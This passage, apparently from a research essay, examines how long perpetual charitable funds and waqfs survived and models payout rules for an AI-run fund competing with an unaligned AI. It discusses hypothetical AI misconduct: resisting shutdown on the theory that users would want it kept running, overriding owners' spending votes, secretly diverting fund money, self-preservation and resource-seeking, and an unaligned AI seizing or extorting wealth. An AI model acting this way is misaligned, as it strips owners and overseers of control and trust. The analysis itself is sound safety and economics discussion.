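Estimates of how many early American colleges failed depend on what counts as a founding. In his classic history of American colleges, Donald Tewksbury searched state laws for college charters and concluded that 81% of the colleges founded before the Civil War had failed. *American Collegiate Populations* objects that many chartered colleges never opened. Arkansas, for example, chartered more than thirty but had none in operation by the 1850s. The book instead looked for colleges that contemporary directories, almanacs and catalogues mentioned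 as operating. It found 241, of which 70% survived into the twentieth century, although about seventy of the 241 may have been only preparatory schools. The lower failure rate is more useful to a founder who already has the money, because it leaves out colleges that were planned but never opened.

The Kent trusts did best. *General comments on the data*, a chapter from a history of charity in the county, follows 436 trusts that supported almshouses, schools and other good causes. Only 38, which had held 2.9% of the original capital, had disappeared by the last report. Most of those had merged with other funds, usually by accident.

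This record is probably too good to be typical. The chapter covers only trusts whose later history is known, which held about 41% of the money endowed in Kent. Even if every other endowment had vanished, about 40% of the county's endowed money would have survived, a loss of less than 0.4% a year over 250 years. Timing also helped, since 270 of the trusts date from after 1600 and so missed the upheavals of the Reformation.

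The Kent trusts show that a fund can survive without keeping its share of wealth. Their value rose from £83,322 to £1,125,583, which may have just about matched inflation, according to the chapter. If the wealth around them grew by only 1% a year in real terms over 250 years, their share of it fell to about a twelfth of what it had been. So few of the trusts failed that they could have compounded much as Hanson imagined, but the trustees spent the income because the founders wanted the trusts to help the poor and teach children.

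The Bursa waqfs fared worse. *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited* (Cizakca 2010) traces 761 of them through court registers and finds that 148 definitely lasted more than a century. The figure of one fifth that Kuran cites comes from this research. The true proportion must be higher, because clerks often left out the district that Cizakca needed to identify a waqf, and because the registers end before any waqf founded after 1723 could reach its hundredth year.

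Cizakca examined 36 of the long-lived waqfs more closely and found that 29 had received additional capital. A waqf in the Orhan Gazi district, which helped residents pay their taxes, may have been much like one of these. In 1785 it lent out 2,729 kuruş and earned 257.5, a return of over 9%. It spent 86.5, or about 3% of the amount lent, and added the other 171 to its capital. Three gifts from two other waqfs had also enlarged its capital.

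Cizakca concludes that additional capital helped waqfs survive. This is plausible, since saved income can cover a bad loan, but a waqf that lasts for a century also has more time to receive gifts. Comparing the capital of surviving and short-lived waqfs at the same age would help separate the two explanations.

These figures settle part of the argument between Gwern and Trammell. All the groups failed much less often than 4.6% a year. Gwern's estimate also covers businesses, which can disappear in a merger without their owners losing any money. But the Bursa registers end in 1823, before the Ottoman government put the empire's waqfs under a ministry. So most of these waqfs did not disappear in that nationalisation, which was the kind of shared failure Trammell had in mind.

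The Kent data complicate Gwern's claim about size. The average lost trust had started with about £63, compared with £191 for the whole group, so small trusts were more likely to disappear. But none of the Kent trusts was nearly as rich as the medieval Church. Medium-sized funds may be the safest if small ones tend to be lost through neglect and very large ones because they attract attention.

### Failures from inside and from outside

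In both Kent and Bursa, the causes that historians describe in detail came mostly from inside the funds, and one was the conduct of managers. In 1785 a trustee named Ahmet Efendi ran six cash waqfs in one district of Bursa. They paid him 50.5 kuruş that year, and he borrowed 79 kuruş from four of them. Cizakca suspects that trustees like him re-lent the money at a profit. Franklin's fund in Philadelphia also lost many of its loans because officials were careless.

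A founder's death removes one of the people most likely to notice such behaviour. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* used the tax returns of American foundations to compare overhead before and after the last living donor died. The ratio of administrative costs to grants rose by about 12%, so a foundation that had spent 10 cents on administration for every dollar of grants would then spend a little over 11. The increase is small, but it fits the idea that managers become less careful once no donor is alive to watch them.

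For most of their history, the Kent trusts had no living founders either, but other people watched over them. *General comments on the data* credits their survival to honest trustees, periodic visits from royal commissioners and, perhaps most of all, the vigilance of the parish. Parishioners knew what the almshouse was supposed to provide and could see whether it did. The beneficiaries of a waqf might know this just as well, but they had no say in who managed it.

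The founders' terms caused other losses. About a third of the Kent trusts whose form is known were rent-charges, which entitled a charity to a fixed sum each year from the owner of a piece of land. As prices rose, the sum bought less. Many of the lost trusts were tiny rent-charges that perhaps nobody thought worth collecting. Bursa's founders made a similar mistake by capping the interest rate their waqfs could charge. Cizakca points out that lenders who were free to charge the market rate would tend to grow at the waqfs' expense.

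Spending alone has rarely ended a fund, but it explains why so many of the surviving funds lost some of their share of wealth. The trustees in Kent and the caretaker of İskender's waqf did exactly what their founders had asked.

The main outside causes of funds ending were governments that wanted the money, courts that rejected the founder's plan, and disasters such as war and fire. Some of these led managers to make decisions that harmed the fund. After a series of fires in Istanbul, waqf caretakers paid for rebuilding by granting very long leases in exchange for large lump sums, and some waqfs eventually lost their property as a result. A well-managed fund can prepare for a fire, but it can do little about a government that takes every fund in the country, and dividing the money among ten funds in that country gives the founder no protection.

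## Could a fund run by AI keep pace with an unaligned AI that saves everything?

An AI managing a perpetual fund would not retire, die or have heirs, which would remove some of the reasons funds have failed. The owners' share of wealth would still depend on the payout rule. Rules that work tolerably at a 5% return can fail quickly at the much higher returns that Trammell and Patel expect after full automation.

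### Three payout rules at a 30% return

Suppose people start with 99% of the world's wealth and an unaligned AI with 1%, both earn 30% a year after inflation, and the AI spends nothing. People could spend their whole real return, which preserves the principal. They could instead spend 3% of the fund's current value each year, or 3% of its starting value each year, adjusted only for inflation. The table gives people's share of wealth under each rule, assuming continuous compounding.

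| Years from the start | Whole real return | 3% of current value | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| 20 | 19.7% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| 50 | under 0.01% | 95.7% | 98.9% |
| 153 | practically nothing | 50% | 98.9% |

The unaligned AI catches up with the fund after about 15 years if people spend the fund's entire return. If they spend 3% of the fund each year, it takes about 153 years, whatever the rate of return.

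Norway's guideline does worst here if a government applies it as written, because it ties spending to the expected real return. The finance ministry has already changed its estimate of that return once. If the ministry raised the estimate to 30%, the Storting could spend 30% of the fund every year and truthfully tell voters that the principal was intact. Norwegians would be much safer if the government kept spending at 3% regardless of the expected return.

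The fixed sum works differently. If the fund starts at H₀, the first year's payout rate is s and the return is r, then after t years the fund is worth

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − s/r) × e^(rt) + H₀ × s/r

The last term never grows, so it soon becomes negligible. People end up with almost exactly what they would have had if they had given away the fraction s/r on the first day and saved the rest. With s at 3% and r at 30%, that fraction is a tenth, which leaves people with 89.1 parts to the AI's 1. Of the three rules, only this one gives the AI what Christiano called a "one-time advantage".

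People could increase their spending over time. If it starts at a share s of their wealth and grows at a rate g, while the fund returns r, the one-time loss is s/(r − g) of their wealth. Spending that grew by 20% a year would double every three and a half years and cost them 30% of their wealth once. Their share would then settle at 98.6%. They would start with a tenth of the income of people who spend the whole return, but would overtake them within 12 years. Their share would keep shrinking only if spending grew as fast as the fund, as it does under a rule of spending a fixed percentage of the fund each year.

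A 30% return could hardly last 153 years, since it would multiply the AI's wealth by about 10^20. The prospect of lower returns is another reason to prefer the fixed sum. After 20 years the fund would be about 360 times its original size, and the payout would be less than 0.01% of it. If returns then collapsed to 1%, the fund would still fall behind the AI's wealth by almost nothing each year, whereas under a 3% rule it would keep falling behind by 3% a year.

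The fixed sum is risky if high returns never arrive. At a 5% return the one-time loss is 60%, and at 2% the payments would empty the fund in about 55 years. Paying the lower of the fixed sum and 3% of the fund's current value would keep it from running out. Persuading voters to accept an unchanged payment from a fund that had grown 360-fold would be harder, and an AI manager might help with that.

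### What an AI manager would change

People can earn the average return on shares without a brilliant manager by buying an index. Norway's fund has done this and has shared in the AI boom. Nicolai Tangen, its chief executive, told the Storting's finance committee that the fund had earned 1,614 billion kroner from the seven largest American technology companies in five years (*Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, 2026). He also warned that the ten largest companies now made up 21.3% of its shares, more than ever before.

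Owning an index does not give people a share of businesses that outsiders cannot buy. If an unaligned AI earned 50% a year from a private company while the index earned 30%, its wealth would match people's in 23 years even if people spent nothing. To keep up, people would need a manager that could find or build equally good businesses, so the skill of the AI running the fund would matter a great deal.

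Lower costs would matter much less, at least for a large fund. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 25 close out report* puts the cost of internal management at 0.023% of the fund in 2025. Even if an AI did this work for free, the saving would be less than a hundredth of what Norway spends from the fund. Small charities have more to gain. One Pennsylvania trust, for example, paid 28% of its income to its trustee.

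An AI has no relatives to hire and no reason to borrow from the fund at a low interest rate, as a trustee in Bursa did. But the company that supplies it might steer the fund towards its own products, and the AI might have aims that nobody intended. In the comments on his post, Christiano said he was particularly worried about people handing their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. A fund that did this would move its wealth to the unaligned AI's side of the formula.

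An AI could also apply one payout rule for centuries without each new generation of trustees reinterpreting it. Christiano wrote in 2019 that machines might well make most decisions within 60 years, which would make passing control from one generation to the next optional. But whoever can retrain or replace the AI can change the rule, so the AI adds little protection if a legislature can retrain or replace it by an ordinary vote.

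### What large funds leave to AI today

Norway's fund uses AI widely but has not let it choose investments on its own. Tangen told the committee that all 680 employees use AI daily and more than half use coding tools. According to Cyprus Mail's *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI driven decisions* (2026), employees mostly use AI to gather information, for example to monitor the 7,000 companies in the portfolio, prepare for meetings or rehearse a contract negotiation. Chief Investment Officer's *World’s Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management* reports that language models screen every company the fund owns. Bloomberg's *Norway Wealth Fund CEO Says AI Ends the Need for Climate Hires* (2025) noted that the fund also planned to use AI to find useful signals in its conversations with companies about climate risk.

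The fund's head of AI, Stian Kirkeberg, expects that agents will eventually make some limited decisions while people monitor them. The fund has held back so far because the tools still make errors. It comes closest to an exception in trading, where AI helps work out when to buy or sell. Tangen said trading costs fell by 30% between 2023 and 2025, saving 4.8 billion kroner, and that AI was one of several causes. The close-out report puts the saving at 5.8 billion kroner and also attributes it to better market conditions. Both figures are less than 0.03% of the fund's value.

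Automation is a poor measure of how much the fund has delegated, because processing a transaction is different from choosing an investment. Norges Bank Investment Management handles 49 million transactions a year, 98% of them automatically, according to *Strategy 28*, its plan for 2026 to 2028. But it also promises in the plan that "technology will augment our judgment, not replace it".

It is too early to tell whether AI has improved the fund's returns. The fund trailed its benchmark in each of the three years when it introduced these tools, but mainly because of property, which cost it 0.39 percentage points a year.

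CPP Investments, which manages Canada's national pension fund, has gone further in experiments. *NBIM on AI cultural and organisational integration* (2025) mentions trials in which CPP's AI agents handled key investment tasks from start to finish, though that is still much less than running a fund. Norway's parliament also decides how much to spend, so the Norwegian fund's AI tools have no control over the payout rate.

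### Whether an AI can be a trustee

A trustee holds property in its own name, owes duties to the beneficiaries and can be sued if it breaks them. American and English law allow only people and organisations with legal personality to do this, so an AI cannot be a trustee. It cannot sit on the board of a Delaware corporation either, because state law requires directors to be human.

A founder could come close to having an AI run the fund by using what American lawyers call a directed trust, in which a trustee holds the property and an adviser tells the trustee how to invest it. The adviser must also be a legal person, so a company would have to take the role and agree to follow the AI's recommendations. Under a uniform act that many states have adopted, the trustee must refuse a direction if following it would be wilful misconduct. People would therefore retain some responsibility even if the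 AI made every ordinary decision.

A limited liability company offers more freedom, because its founders can write most of its rules and oblige its managers to follow a program's recommendations. In 2021 Wyoming passed a law that lets software help run such a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a founder could go further by binding the company to a program's decisions and then resigning as its last member. In many states, a company dissolves after about 90 days without members, so a court might not accept the arrangement.

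A human or corporate trustee is probably an advantage for a fund that belongs to the public, because a court can remove the trustee and order its successor to use a different AI. But a court or a new trustee could also relax the payout rule, which weakens the fund's commitment to it.

### When the owners want to spend

AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Wei Dai argued in reply to Christiano that there is a "fundamental tension" between corrigibility and long-run success. People make mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid, and an AI that goes along with those mistakes will fall behind one that has nobody to obey.

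Dai gave the example of playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may realise that the opponent is gaining a better position, but can do nothing about it except let another AI choose every move. The owners of a fund could have the same difficulty with investments. If they vetoed every investment they didn't understand, and this cost the fund five percentage points of return a year, the unaligned AI would catch up in 92 years even if the owners spent nothing.

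Christiano answered that an aligned AI should serve what its users would want on reflection, and that they would want it to gather whatever resources prove useful. Users might rely on other AIs to help evaluate a plan too complicated for them to follow. But Dai and another commenter, riceissa, pointed out that what people want now can conflict with what they would want on reflection. An AI that believed its users would, on reflection, want it to keep running might resist when they tried to shut it down. Christiano accepted that it may be safer to make an AI corrigible in every case, even when its users would prefer something else on reflection.

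Suppose the owners of a fund vote to spend 10% of it this year, and the AI running it predicts that they will regret it. The AI probably should not refuse, because spending 10% once lowers people's share of wealth only from 99% to 98.9%. But if they spent 10% every year, the unaligned AI would be as rich as people in 46 years.

So the AI could warn the owners and then pay. For a permanent increase in the payout rate, the founders could require two votes several years apart. People could check that the AI was enforcing this rule by looking at the dates and counting the votes. If it instead overrode them based on a prediction of what they would want after long reflection, they could not check the prediction, and the AI would look much like an unaligned one.

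This doesn't fully answer Dai. If people voted twice for 10%, they would lose their share of wealth, and a corrigible AI would help them do it. But if the AI could overrule even that decision, it is hard to see how the fund would still belong to them.

### What a lock gives up

A fund that nobody may ever spend gives people none of the flexible influence that Christiano wanted them to keep, however large it becomes.

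He compared two sixteenth-century nobles. One has very specific wishes for the future and no obvious way to impose them. The other expects later generations to be wiser and wants them to decide, so he only has to make sure that civilisation does nothing rash in the meantime. The founders of a fund could follow the second noble's example by limiting how fast their successors spend the money but not what they spend it on.

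They could also allow for emergencies. If people lived on the fixed sum and also spent a tenth of the fund once every ten years, the unaligned AI would need more than 400 years to catch up. A lock can therefore be fairly loose and still be mostly effective, as long as exceptions are rare.

Strict enforcement by an AI could make badly designed rules more harmful. An AI that never bent a rule would have refused the long leases that kept some waqfs' buildings in repair, but it would also have stopped Ahmet Efendi from borrowing from the waqfs he managed. Founders would therefore gain from strict enforcement only as far as their rules were good. Since nobody can foresee what a fund will need in 200 years, founders should give someone the power to amend the rules and accept that whoever holds it may misuse it.

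### Keeping the manager within its mandate

A payout rule is useless if the AI ignores it. Norway's finance ministry already sets limits for the human managers of its sovereign wealth fund that outsiders can check. One limit is that the expected gap between the fund's return and its benchmark, by a standard statistical measure, may not exceed 1.25 percentage points in normal markets. At the end of 2025 it was 0.37. A limit like this would expose a reckless bet by an AI, but it might not reveal small payments to accounts that the AI secretly controlled.

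An AI manager would have to stay within the fund's mandate for decades while having access to a great deal of money, and current systems don't inspire much confidence that it would. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) cites several studies suggesting that even rudimentary AI systems can pursue, or show an interest in, goals such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves.

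A 1% chance each year that the AI manager takes everything reduces the fund's expected value as much as spending another 1% a year would. Dividing the money among AIs from several developers would make a total loss less likely if the AIs' faults were independent. But if the developers trained them in similar ways, the same faults might appear in all of them at once, much as one decree could close every waqf in a country.

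Outsiders may attack the fund too. Tangen described a race with criminals who use AI, in which Norway's fund must try to stay a step ahead and, when it fails, quickly detect and repair the damage.

### Holding property against a stronger rival

In August 2026 Tangen told an audience that no country had ever kept so large a fortune over time, and that fortunes are always lost in the end, according to Digi.no's *Tangen: Oljefondet sårbart for KI-boble* (2026). He cited the crash of 1929, when shares fell by 80%. The next day the fund announced its largest half-yearly gain ever in kroner, 1,753 billion. A fund competing with a powerful unaligned AI would also face the danger that the AI might simply take the money.

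Thompson is more hopeful than most. He imagines an AI that cares nothing for people but wants zinc that they own. If a government can punish theft, and loses less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI will buy the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move their production to a rival's territory, so the AI takes only part of what they make. Even an AI without rivals may take only part, because people who lose everything have no reason to produce more.

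Write S for what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, s for what it gets in each later year from people who have given up, and T for what it could take every year without discouraging them. If the AI values next year's zinc at δ times this year's, it holds back when

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI holds back when δ is at least 0.5, so it would have to be very impatient to plunder. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan. In his bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, but people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive until it pays in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

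The incentive in his model protects what people will produce in future, but a fund consists of things they already own. If the example included a fund worth 1,000 that the AI could seize in the first year, S would rise to 1,010, and the AI would hold back only if δ were at least 0.996. An AI that discounted the future by as little as 1% a year would take the fund. It would have little reason to leave the shares and machines with people, since they would earn just as much if it owned them. After full automation, T would also shrink, because people would produce little that the AI wanted.

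Being able to leave is more promising, because a fund can move more easily than a population. If several powerful AIs competed to attract capital, a fund could spread its wealth among their territories and withdraw from any that took too much. This works only if the AIs don't collude and none can stop the fund from leaving.

The AI could also demand payment instead of taking the fund by force. Christiano considered a minority with 1% of the world's resources that threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half, a strategy the majority cannot copy. Smaller demands would also be dangerous, because each payment would make the AI richer and people poorer. The AI would draw level in about 460 years if people spent 1% of their fund a year on themselves, but in 68 years if they paid that 1% to the AI.

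### Values that are expensive to keep

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values might lose even if every AI did what its owner wanted. He separates labour from the values that direct it. An AI assistant could earn money for its owner to use, much as an AI-run fund would. He calls this idea alien but takes it seriously, because it means that people's values could stay competitive after their labour no longer was.

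Carlsmith's main counterexample to strategy-stealing is a "locust-like" value system, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An agent with these values might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy, even to make paperclips, would not copy that strategy.

Bargaining would not help, because a locust has nothing it would rather do with the resources, whereas both sides in an ordinary arms race would rather spend less on weapons and so have a reason to make a deal. A less worried commenter on the talk gave defenders about an 80% chance of having the advantage in space. With that advantage, people could keep the galaxies they had reached without matching the locusts' growth. Nobody knows enough about space warfare to rely on a number like that, and Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about it.

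His less exotic examples are easier to apply to a fund. People may refuse to lie or steal, they may stop to think about whether a profitable plan is right, and they have fragile bodies to protect. Scruples that lower a fund's return shrink its share of wealth, just as spending does. Norges Bank Investment Management says that good governance and sustainable business support its returns, so some scruples may do no financial harm. Competition with an unaligned AI would put pressure on those that do, and people might reasonably keep them and accept a smaller share.

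### Restraining the rival instead

People who hold 99% of the world's wealth don't have to outsave an unaligned AI. Christiano noted that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad without copying the minority's behavior. Carlsmith also thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competitors like his locusts.

A tax is the mildest form of control over the AI. A levy of just under 3% on its wealth would offset a 3% payout rate, but if people follow Norway's guideline at a 30% return, the levy has to be nearly 30%, which is almost everything the AI earns. If people instead spend a fixed sum, the necessary tax falls towards zero as the fund grows, so limiting their own spending this way leaves them with much less need to control the AI's.

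Thompson's model suggests why a government might put off even a small tax. In it, people punish theft only when they would lose more from the theft than from punishing it, and he thinks they may sensibly tolerate some harm from AI, as they tolerate some crime. Because people's share falls slowly at first, a government that considered each year separately might never find the loss worth a fight. By the time the losses became large, the AI would be much harder to tax.

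A minimum spending rate for the AI could also hold the ratio steady. As with the limits that Trammell and Patel proposed for human savers, investment could be disguised as spending. A worse problem is that the minimum would require the AI to spend money on its own goals, which by assumption people do not share. For example, it might want to cover the land with computers.

The bluntest option is to ban AI from owning property. In a sense the law already does this, since an AI has no legal personality and cannot hold title to anything. But an AI could control wealth through a company with compliant human directors, or through people who follow its advice, so an effective ban would have to cover control as well as title. If the ban covered every AI, officials would not have to decide which ones were unaligned. People could still have an AI advise a fund that human trustees owned and supervised.

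A ban would also give an AI less reason to cooperate. In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI pays people in advance only if it values the future enough. Its discount factor must be at least what it gets by ignoring people divided by what it gets from trade. If these are worth 6 and 10, the minimum is 0.6. If a ban reduced the gain from trade to 7, the minimum would rise to about 0.86. This matters little while people can still punish an AI. If they expect to lose that power, it may be wiser to let the AI keep some taxed wealth so that it has something to lose.

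Whoever enforced such a ban would need the power to trace hidden ownership anywhere in the world and confiscate what they found. Carlsmith worries that the power needed to hold back dangerous competitors could produce a tyranny, or a world that stops learning and changing. A government that could seize everything an AI owned could also easily seize a human endowment. The Ottoman ministry that took control of the empire's waqfs, for example, spent some of their income on palaces.
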